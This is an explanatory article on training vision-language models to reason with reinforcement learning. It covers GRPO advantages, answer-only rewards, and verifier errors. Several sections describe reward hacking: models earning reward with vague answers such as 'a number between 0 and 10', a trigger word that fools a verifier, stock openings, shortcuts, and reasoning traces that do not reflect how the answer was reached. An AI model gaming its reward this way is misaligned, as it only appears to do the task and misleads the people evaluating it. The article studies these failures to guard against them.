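# Reinforcement learning for reasoning in vision-language models: how reasoning traces are scored and where rewards for the final answer mislead

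## How vision-language models are trained to reason by reward

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to read charts, solve geometry problems from a diagram, find objects in photographs and operate software from screenshots. Since early 2025, developers have used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach many of them to reason. The model writes several worked solutions to one question, a program scores each one, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring solutions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

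The reward usually depends only on the model's final answer. It takes little compute, because a short program can compare the answer with a reference, and training on it raises benchmark scores. But a solution that misdescribes the picture and still reaches the right answer earns the same reward as a sound one. Much research has therefore gone into scoring the reasoning itself, with mixed success.

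### From a picture to tokens

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and predicts the next token from all the vectors before it. To handle images, a typical vision-language model (VLM) adds two components in front of the language model. The vision encoder, a neural network, divides the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each, mixing in information from the other patches. The projector, usually a much smaller network, converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the format the language model takes. The language model then processes image and text tokens in the same way, as one sequence.

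If the encoder uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels and the projector merges each block of four patches into one token, a picture of 1,120 by 840 pixels becomes 40 × 30 = 1,200 tokens, more than most questions about it would take. The hosting company FriendliAI's copy of the model card for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the model as a "Causal Language Model with Vision Encoder" with a hidden dimension of 4,096, so each image token would be a list of 4,096 numbers.

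Model names often give sizes in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. For example, 9B means nine billion parameters. Some names give two figures, one for the total and one for the parameters used for each token. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes dense models, which use every parameter for every token, from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part. GLM-4.5V has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. Most published experiments on reasoning rewards use open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, which are much smaller and less capable than the strongest systems.

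### Imitation first, then reward

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. The trace and answer together are a rollout. The model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the same question produces different rollouts, and reinforcement learning needs that variety. In VLMs, a trace commonly starts with a description of the image, then reasons from it. *MIRL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats the description as a bottleneck because later reasoning is unlikely to recover a detail that the description misses and the question depends on. This holds strictly only if the model answers from its description alone. In an ordinary VLM, the image tokens stay in the sequence, so every later token can still draw on them.

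Training for reasoning usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model imitates example traces token by token, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the next token of the example and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The reinforcement learning then starts from a model that already writes in the desired manner.

Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-R1*, produced 200,000 example reasoning traces without human annotators. A vision-language model (VLM) first wrote a caption and a short piece of reasoning for each question. The researchers gave this text back to a VLM with the image and asked for a description containing every detail needed to answer. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, then received the description instead of the image and wrote a long trace. The researchers kept the traces whose final answer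 matched the reference, used rules to remove logically inconsistent ones, and paired the rest with the original images. The VLM trained on these traces therefore learned to reason about images from a model that had not seen them, and the traces had been selected partly by their final answers before reinforcement learning began.

Huang and colleagues thought the imitation stage was necessary. When they applied reinforcement learning without it, using 10,000 maths questions, the model struggled to produce long, self-questioning traces. Further training lengthened the traces, but without much gain in accuracy. With the imitation stage, the model rambled, and its correct solutions were mostly the short ones, so they capped the length at about 4,000 tokens early in the reinforcement learning and at 8,000 later. The finished 7B model scored 73.5% on MathVista, a benchmark of maths questions with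 images, against 68.1% for the Qwen2.5-VL-7B model it started from.

Meng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MM-Eureka*, started from the instruction-tuned version of the same 7B model, skipped the example traces, and reached 73.0%. The team that used 200,000 traces scored only half a point higher, though the comparison is loose because the two teams trained on different questions. Imitation seems to teach a manner of reasoning more than it improves benchmark accuracy. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VL-Rethinker*, also trained without traces from a stronger model. Their scores rose, but explicit self-correction mostly failed to appear, unlike in text-only training. To produce it, they appended a prompt to rethink after a finished response, let the model continue, kept the continuations that ended in a correct answer, and trained the model to imitate those.

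### The reward

The standard reward adds two terms:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda R_{\text{format}}.$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response keeps to a fixed layout, with the trace inside one pair of markers and the answer inside another, so that a program can find the answer. The weight $\lambda$ varies. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gave the two terms equal weight, as Huang and colleagues did for images. Meng and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for the layout. Neither term depends on the content of the trace, so the total is an outcome reward (a score for the final answer) plus a score for layout.

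Several later recipes drop the format term. The text-only study *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it, arguing that it can hinder exploration. *Spatial-Zero* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewards correctness alone and gives 0 to any response from which the program cannot extract an answer, so format still affects the reward without a separate term.

The verifier is the program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. For a class label or a multiple-choice letter, an exact match is enough. For a number or formula, the verifier must recognise equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Meng and colleagues used Math-Verify, an open-source tool that extracts and compares mathematical answers. They also kept only fill-in-the-blank questions for training. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and each lucky guess would have reinforced whatever trace came before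 it.

When the answer is a location in the image, the check can give partial credit. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and reference boxes divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the prediction is shifted 20 pixels to the right, they share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. For object detection, *Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) added the average IoU over all the boxes in a response to the format term and a confidence term. A box given a confidence of 0.9 contributes 0.9 to the confidence term if it matches a real object and 0.1 if it matches nothing, so overconfidence lowers the reward. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (2025) instead used a pass/fail threshold at an IoU of 0.5. In the example, a shift of 20 pixels would pass and one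 of 40 pixels (an IoU of 0.43) would fail.

Free text has no such formula, so a model has to do the comparison. This can be a judge, which is prompted to grade the answer, or a reward model, which is trained on examples of better and worse responses. DeepSeek-AI used trained reward models for open-ended requests. It used the preference-based ones only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises but the work doesn't improve. For mathematics, code and logic, the company used fixed rules to avoid reward hacking, although rule-based verifiers also make mistakes.

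### Group relative policy optimization, with numbers

A training algorithm uses the reward to update the model. The most common algorithm in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Say the question is how many cups on a table are blue, and the reference answer is 3. The model samples five rollouts, which end in 3, 3, 4, 2 and 4. Leaving the format term aside, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.49. GRPO gives each rollout an advantage, its distance from the mean in units of the standard deviation:

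$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R},$$

where $R_i$ is the rollout's reward, $\bar R$ the group's mean reward and $s_R$ the standard deviation. The two correct rollouts get an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49 = +1.22, and the three wrong ones get (0 − 0.4)/0.49 = −0.82. The update weights every token by its rollout's advantage, which raises the probability of tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers that of tokens in the wrong ones. If a correct rollout mentions a red cup that is not in the image, the words about the cup also get a weight of +1.22.

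With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantages depend only on the share $p$ of correct rollouts. A correct rollout gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A correct rollout on a hard question therefore gets a large advantage. If one rollout in sixteen is correct, it gets +3.87 and each of the fifteen failures gets −0.26.

The full objective comes from researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who set it out in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each token $t$ of rollout $i$ has the value

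$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled. GRPO averages these values over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group, and updates the model to increase the result. Until the model samples new rollouts, clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a fixed margin, often around 20%, in the direction set by its advantage. The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from the token probabilities of a reference copy, usually an earlier version of itself, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

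The weight on the KL penalty has tended to fall. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty in 2026. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also changes how the loss is averaged over tokens. The original GRPO is lenient towards long mistakes, because each token of a wrong 1,000-token rollout gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a wrong 100-token rollout. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts the same.

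The size of the group also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B model with DAPO, using 8, 12 or 16 rollouts per question. The average score over six benchmarks rose from 54.8% before training to 66.3%, 69.2% and 69.8% respectively, so most of the benefit of a bigger group came between 8 and 12 rollouts.

When the rollouts for a question are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the question uses compute without providing a learning signal. This problem gets worse as the model improves. If it answers a question correctly 95% of the time, all sixteen rollouts will be correct in 44% of cases. In *VL-Rethinker*, Wang and colleagues found that the share of questions with non-zero advantages fell from about 40% to below 20% within 256 update steps when training a 72B model. To compensate, they replayed earlier rollouts, favouring those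 with large positive or negative advantages. Meng and colleagues trained only on groups with mixed results. In their comparison run without this filter, accuracy on the training questions rose at first and then collapsed to nearly zero.

With a format reward, GRPO can reinforce the required layout as strongly as a correct answer. Suppose all five answers are wrong but two of the responses follow the layout. If the format reward is 0.5, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are again +1.22 and −0.82. Once every rollout follows the layout, the format term adds the same constant to every reward and cancels out.

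### From text to images

GRPO was designed to use less computation than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm it replaced. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the group's average reward as the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a 7B text model with 64 rollouts per question. In this first version, a trained reward model scored the rollouts, and one variant scored every step of the solution.

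The same team found that after training, the majority answer among many samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right had not grown. The training had made the model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. Meng and colleagues similarly found that their VLMs had difficulty picking up new knowledge this way. These findings are consistent with how the update works, since it can only reweight rollouts that the model itself produced. However, neither team tested very large models or very long runs, and a model that combines its known steps more reliably may well solve problems it never solved before.

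The method became famous in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek-AI first trained a model, R1-Zero, with rule-based rewards and without example traces. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts. The traces were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the company trained the model on a few thousand readable examples before starting reinforcement learning, an order that *Vision-R1* adopted. It also added a small reward for keeping to one language, although this slightly lowered performance.

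Within weeks, researchers tried to apply the recipe to images. Meng and colleagues mention two early attempts, R1-V, which improved on simple counting tasks, and LMM-R1, whose gains came mainly from text-only data. In March 2025 Liu and colleagues showed that the reward could also be used outside mathematics. They trained a 2B model to tell apart similar flowers, pets, aircraft and cars from about 100 pictures, one per category. Average accuracy rose from 56.0% to 80.3%, while imitation training on the same pictures lowered it to 51.7%. *Vision-R1* and *MM-Eureka* appeared the same month and *VL-Rethinker* in April, and all three dealt mostly with maths and science questions. *MM-Eureka*'s models trained only on mathematics but also improved in physics, chemistry and biology. *VL-Rethinker* applied the method to a model with 72 billion parameters and raised its MathVista score from 74.8%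 to 80.4%.

### Current practice

By 2026 reinforcement learning had become an ordinary stage in building large open multimodal models. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot describes training its model with joint pre-training on text and images, "zero-vision SFT" (supervised fine-tuning), and joint reinforcement learning on both. According to unofficial notes on *Kimi K2.5*, the fine-tuning stage taught by imitation using only text, with image operations written as program code, and reinforcement learning with outcome rewards then covered visual tasks such as counting, locating objects, and reading charts and documents. *Vision-R1* did nearly the reverse, using imitation to teach the visual reasoning style and reward to refine it. Unofficial notes on *Kimi K3*, the successor to K2.5, describe imitation followed by reinforcement learning of nine specialist models, which then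 serve as teachers for a single model.

The Qwen team has published more about the reward itself. In *HopChain*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models of 35 and 397 billion parameters with a reward of 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference and 0 for anything else. They used the advantage formula worked through above and SAPO, a successor to GRPO that replaces the hard clip with a gate that fades out gradually. They also added new questions to the existing training data. Each one chains several observations, so that the model has to find one object in order to identify the next, and ends in a single number. Several people solved each question independently, and the team kept only the questions on which they agreed. Adding these questions improved results on 20 of 24 benchmarks at both sizes. The result matters because the models are far larger than those in most of the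 literature, and because the team tried to improve reasoning by changing the questions, without scoring the trace.

Qwen's model card lists the scale of reinforcement learning among the main advances of Qwen3.5, and much of that training now happens in environments where the model acts over many turns. *Visual-RFT++* (2026) similarly extends the *Visual-RFT* approach towards tool use. Developers of the strongest closed models publish much less about their rewards, so it is hard to say how closely they follow these methods.

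The 2025 recipe has changed little in academic work. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (October 2026) still trained a 7B model with standard GRPO and a reward for correctness and format. In November, Li and colleagues also used GRPO, on models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, but changed the source of the reference answers. Their system writes programs that build three-dimensional scenes, renders pictures of the scenes, and computes the correct answers from the geometry. After three rounds, the 9B model's average over six spatial benchmarks had risen from 50.1% to 53.4%.

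## What a reward for the final answer cannot tell apart

An outcome reward gives a right answer the same score whether it came from a careful reading of the picture, two mistakes that cancel out, or a guess. How much this matters depends on which faults the training then makes more common. This section therefore separates four properties that a trace with a right answer can have or lack.

### Four properties of a trace

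Suppose a bar chart shows that a shop sold 40 umbrellas in March, 60 in April and 50 in May. The question is how many more it sold in April than in March, and the reference answer is 20.

A trace has valid steps if each inference follows from what comes before it, even if the starting facts are false. It is grounded if its claims about the image are true, consistent if the final answer follows from the trace, and causally faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. All five responses below give 20 as the final answer.

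| Trace | What fails |
|---|---|
| April is 60 and March is 40. 60 − 40 = 20. | Nothing, if the model really got the answer this way |
| April is 60 and March is 40. The gap between two bars is half the smaller bar, which gives 20. | Valid steps |
| April is 70 and March is 50. 70 − 50 = 20. | Grounding |
| April is 60. I have not read March, so I will guess 20. | Consistency |
| April is 60 and March is 40. 60 − 40 = 20. (The model had settled on 20 before it wrote any of this.) | Causal faithfulness |

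The rule about half the smaller bar works only when the larger bar is exactly one and a half times the smaller. The trace that misreads both bars by 10 would fail on a question about April alone. The admitted guess is a slightly artificial case, because an inconsistent trace will often lack causal faithfulness too. If a model compares April with May, concludes that the difference is 10 and then answers 20, the trace omits whatever produced the 20.

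The traces in the first and last rows are identical word for word, so no judge could tell them apart by reading them. A test for causal faithfulness has to change something and check whether the answer changes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut the trace off at successive points and make the model answer early. They take the causal sense of "faithfulness" from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). If the model is as likely to answer 20 after three words as after the whole trace, the rest of the trace made no difference to the answer. A large difference is weaker evidence, because it shows that the text affects the answer but not that it does so in the way it describes.

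Biases are one reason a trace may not show the real cause of an answer. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) cites Turpin and colleagues' finding that models' reasoning tends to drift towards biases, whether existing or induced. If a bias determines the answer but the trace gives other reasons for it, the trace is unfaithful in the causal sense, even if it reads sensibly.

Many papers, including some on VLMs, use "faithful" in a weaker sense, such as for a trace that matches the image or an answer that matches the trace. In text question answering, *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as faithful if the required evidence supports it. The trace in the last row of the table meets that standard because the chart supports everything in it. The standard is reasonable, but it is close to grounding and does not test how the model reached its answer.

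### The argument and its premises

Call a trace sound if it has all four properties and unsound otherwise. The case against rewarding only the answer then runs as follows:

1. The reward depends only on the final answer.
2. Some unsound traces end in right answers.
3. The update gives every token of a rollout the same weight, and that weight is positive when the answer is right and some other answers in the group are wrong.
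4. So the update reinforces unsound traces that end in right answers.

Apart from any reward for layout, a reward for the final answer gives the same score to all reasoning traces that end in the same answer, because it checks only that answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this compression, because the scoring rule puts many different behaviours into one class.

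Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the second premise in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They inspected solutions to competition mathematics problems by hand and found that Qwen2.5-32B, a text model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. These answers are hard to guess, so the flawed traces must often have contained something useful, such as a correct pattern without a proof. On an easier question, the model could get the right answer just by guessing.

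The third premise is the GRPO rule that reinforced the words about a nonexistent red cup in the earlier example. The same rule can also penalize correct steps. If a trace reads both bars correctly but gets the subtraction wrong, the rule gives a negative weight to the readings as well as to the mistake.

### When sound reasoning wins anyway

The conclusion is about single rollouts. It does not follow that unsound reasoning becomes more common, because the update also reinforces sound traces that end in right answers, and these may be right more often. Wen and colleagues turned this objection into a theorem. Let $s$ be the share of rollouts with sound traces, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound trace ends in a right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does. The mean reward is

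$$\mu = s\alpha + (1-s)\beta,$$

and in a large group the average advantages are

$$\bar A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = -\frac{s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

with $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward. The sign depends only on whether $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. If it is, sound traces gain on average, even when they start out rare.

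Suppose a model reasons soundly in 20% of its rollouts and guesses among four options in the rest. Sound reasoning gives the correct answer 90% of the time, and guessing does so 25% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.38, and the standard deviation is 0.49. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives every correct answer an advantage of +1.28, even a lucky guess, and every wrong answer −0.78. Guessing still declines because there are on average three wrong guesses for each lucky one, which makes its average advantage −0.27, compared with +1.07 for sound reasoning.

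Suppose instead that the unsound traces follow a shortcut. For example, the questions might ask which month had the highest sales after several adjustments, and the shortcut is to pick the last bar, which is correct in 70% of the training charts. Sound reasoning succeeds 60% of the time, about what a five-step solution would achieve if each step were right 90% of the time. The mean reward is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.68. Sound reasoning now has an average advantage of −0.17 and the shortcut +0.04, so training makes the shortcut more common. The effect is weaker than in the guessing example, since the gap between the two advantages is 0.21 instead of 1.34, but it would accumulate over many updates.

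In general, training makes a way of answering more common if it succeeds more often than the model's current average. With only two ways of answering, this reduces to comparing $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With more than two, a shortcut can become more common even though sound reasoning succeeds more often. If 10% of rollouts use sound reasoning and succeed 90% of the time, 20% use a shortcut that succeeds 50% of the time, and 70% guess among four options, the average success rate is 36.5%. Sound reasoning and the shortcut both exceed that average, so both grow at the expense of guessing. The shortcut starts to decline only once the average passes 50%.

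These formulas simplify training by assuming large groups, leaving out clipping, and treating each way of answering as if an update could make it more or less likely without affecting the others. A real update changes weights that all of the model's responses share. The formulas also apply only to the training questions, and a shortcut that training reinforces on those questions may fail on others.

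Wen and colleagues also found experimental support for the optimistic case. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and had an 8B model check each trace several times. When only the answer counted, the original model caught up if given enough attempts, as DeepSeek's researchers had found. When the trace also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The benefit was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. In their own training run, the share of correct answers that also had correct traces rose from the first steps.

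This is good evidence that rewarding answers can improve reasoning when wrong reasoning seldom reaches the right answer. It is weaker evidence about images, because the training problems had whole-number answers and no pictures to misread. A model made the judgements at scale, although the researchers checked some of the hardest cases. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their key assumption, $\alpha > \beta$, may not always hold, and that training could then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

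### When soundness makes no difference to the score

The case $\alpha = \beta$ seems at least as important for VLMs as the shortcut case. Both average advantages are then zero, and the reward pushes in neither direction. For example, misreading two bars by the same amount leaves the difference between them correct, so training only on questions about such differences would neither encourage nor discourage the misreading. Similarly, a model that chooses its answer before writing a correct justification is right exactly as often as one that uses the justification. An answer reward affects the four properties only through their effect on the success rate, and causal faithfulness may have no such effect.

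Yu and colleagues' results fit this. They trained text models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles and scored the traces before and after training. They used the cutting test described earlier to measure whether a trace influenced the answer. To measure sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the trace and checked whether another model gave the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and question together. A trace can be easy to check without having influenced the answer, or can influence it while being too vague to check.

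For the 3B model, the causal score fell on 19 of 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without a trace did as well as one trained with a trace, or slightly better. On the other tasks, training with a trace was better by about 18 percentage points. So the reward did little to keep the reasoning meaningful on tasks where reasoning did not help. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

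Tasks that began with high scores also tended to end with them, and the correlation was stronger for sufficiency (0.62) than for causal importance (0.40). On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, the researchers first had the model imitate traces from o3-mini, a stronger model. After 64 examples and the usual reinforcement learning, the causal importance score ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples. The answer reward could maintain and extend a useful habit learned by imitation, but had not produced that habit alone.

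A reward for the final answer also stops correcting flawed reasoning once every rollout in a group reaches the right answer. Wen and colleagues found that after 180 training steps, their model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial share of its responses to them still contained flawed reasoning. Near-perfect training accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the traces are sound.

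### Multiple-choice and free-form questions

The answer format sets a minimum for $\beta$, which is 25% with four options. In the guessing example above, guesses contribute 0.20 of the 0.38 mean reward, so more than half of the rewarded rollouts are guesses, even though guessing as a whole is declining. If the same question asks for a number and a guess succeeds only 2% of the time, the mean drops to 0.196 and guesses make up 8% of the rewarded rollouts. The gap between the two average advantages grows from 1.34 to 2.22, so the update separates the two behaviours faster. It also gives less weight to accidental successes.

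Options also make better shortcuts possible. A model that can rule out two of the four as implausible has a 50% chance of guessing correctly without looking at the image. That is better than reading a hard chart carefully, if careful reading succeeds only 45% of the time. The formula therefore suggests a particular risk for hard multiple-choice questions, because difficulty lowers $\alpha$ while the options keep $\beta$ from falling.

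Like Meng and colleagues, *GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two VLMs, prefers fill-in-the-blank questions, and it converts multiple-choice questions with a unique answer into that format. This does less to prevent lucky guesses when few answers are plausible. For example, a model that always answers 2 to the free-form question "How many people are in the photo?" may be right quite often. The format does not help at all if the text of the question gives the answer away, which experiments that remove the image can test.

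### When the verifier is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed a perfect verifier, which is harder to achieve with free-form answers. A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that rules for matching answers mostly err by rejecting right ones, while models that judge answers tend to err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a benchmark of text mathematics problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Small details of the setup can also change the results greatly. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical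 to the reference.

If the errors are random, their effect is simple. Write $\rho^+$ for the false positive rate and $\rho^-$ for the false negative rate. A right answer then earns an average reward of $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one $\rho^+$, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, $J$ is 0.7. In the guessing example, this reduces the difference in average reward between sound reasoning and guessing from 0.65 to 0.455, but sound reasoning still earns more. The reward stops carrying information about correctness only when $J$ reaches zero. When $J$ is negative, wrong answers earn more on average than correct ones. For the two MATH-500 verifiers, $J$ is about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the model.

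Training can still work when a lot of the rewards are randomly wrong. In one study in the survey, a 7B Qwen text model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But this tolerance depends on the model, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%.

Verifier errors that a model can trigger are much more dangerous. If a verifier accepts any response that contains a certain phrase, responses with that phrase succeed more often than average, so by the rule above they become more common. In a controlled test where the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", the trained model ended up solving 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% when trained with a clean verifier. When another team trained a model against a judge that favoured stock openings, 94% of the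 model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". Such failures can occur even when the overall error rate before training is low. Gupta and Joshi argue that what matters is whether the model can find the error and reproduce it.

They also point out that what counts as a false positive depends on what the designer wants. If the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, even if the verifier has compared the answers perfectly. A shortcut is then an error in the reward that a better answer checker cannot remove. The model can trigger it at will, as it can with the magic word, but the shortcut also gives right answers on the training questions.

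*GLM-4.1V-Thinking* gives the clearest account of verifier errors in VLM training. The team trained on many kinds of visual question at once, and in one run they had carefully tuned the verifier for science and mathematics but not those for some other image questions. On the other single-image questions, the model changed its outputs in ways that raised the reward but not accuracy. On questions about several images, it learned shortcuts that the verifier repeatedly accepted by mistake. After step 150, the reward for science and mathematics stopped rising and scores on MathVista and two other benchmarks in that area dropped sharply, even though the verifier for that area was sound.

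In pilot experiments of more than 500 training iterations, some of the models used to grade answers gave high rewards to vague responses. When asked to count something, the model being trained answered "a correct number between 0 and 10". When asked for a speed in a relativity problem, it replied that the velocity was very close to that of light. To prevent this, the team made the model mark its final answer explicitly and wrote separate checks for each domain. For example, "43" and "43.0" are the same answer in mathematics but not when the task is to copy text from an image.

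The team concludes that a single weak verifier can collapse the whole training run. The curves show damage spreading between domains, which is plausible because all the tasks share one set of weights. But the curves come from one run with several weak verifiers, so the size of the effect and how often it occurs remain uncertain.

### Gains from random rewards

Rewards that carry no information about whether an answer is correct can still raise a model's score. When a coin toss decides the reward, $J$ is zero, and every way of answering has the same average advantage. Yet in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text model, with randomly assigned rewards and raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. In the first version of the paper, they also reported gains of 13.8 points from rewarding only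 the format and 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers.

They attributed this to clipping, which allows larger absolute increases in the probability of tokens that are already likely. With a margin of 20%, a token's probability can rise by 0.1 if it starts at 0.5, but by only 0.002 if it starts at 0.01. Random updates could therefore push a model towards what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tended to reason by writing program code without running it. The share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90%, and this way of reasoning happened to correlate with correct answers. The same rewards often brought no improvement in Llama and OLMo models.

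Later work has disputed most of this, though not the observation itself. One objection is that the model had seen the test problems before (contamination). According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. The starting score was also easy to beat. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the original team improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% without training by replacing the default prompt with a "spurious" one.

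Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal. In their experiments, clipping made the model's outputs less varied, which does not by itself make them better. They also obtained gains with Llama and QwQ models, so contamination in one model family cannot fully explain the gains. They suggest that random rewards harm an accurate model less because it produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

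The newest account puts more weight on the starting model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised test questions cannot be the full explanation. They took two checkpoints of a 7B OLMo model, one from the end of its main training on general text and one from shortly after it moved to more selective data. In 16 paired runs, both checkpoints learned from the same rollouts with the same random rewards. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the rewarded answers were identical, the difference must have come from the model being trained.

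The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. Most runs gained far less than the best one, but the results suggest that random updates can sometimes bring out an ability the model already has. The exact mechanism is still unsettled.

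None of these experiments involved images. The GLM team's experience does not contradict them, because a model can learn to exploit a judge that accepts vague answers but cannot learn to influence a random reward. The main lesson for VLM research is that a higher benchmark score after training on correct answers does not show that the correctness of the reward caused the gain, let alone that the reasoning improved. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing against runs with random and format-only rewards, and using more than one family of models. The second recommendation matters because 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

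## Earning the reward without using the image

Blind training is a control that measures how much of a gain does not depend on the training images, much as random rewards measure how much does not depend on rewarding correct answers. Researchers remove the training images or replace them with a blank canvas, keep the rest of the training setup the same, and then test the model with real images. If it improves almost as much as a normally trained model, the normal gain is poor evidence that training improved the model's visual perception.

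### Training without pictures

In the most detailed experiment of this kind, *Same Reward, Different Skills* trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 GRPO steps on 1,288 questions from Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and rewarded only correct answers. Four versions of the training differed in what came with each question: the real image, a caption written by a model that had not seen the question, nothing, or a uniform gray canvas. Before training, the model's accuracy on 601 test questions with real images was 0.175. The table gives the gains, averaged over three runs.

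| What came with each training question | Gain when tested with real images | Gain when tested with no images |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | +0.238 | +0.036 |
| Caption | +0.171 | +0.037 |
| No image | +0.137 | +0.044 |
| Gray canvas | +0.125 | +0.032 |

Training on gray canvases gave about half the gain of training on real images. The share was higher for the 7B model, which the team trained once on real images and once on gray canvases. Its number of correct answers rose from 141 to 290 with real images and to 257 with gray canvases, so gray canvases gave 78% of the gain (with a 95% interval from 64% to 92%).

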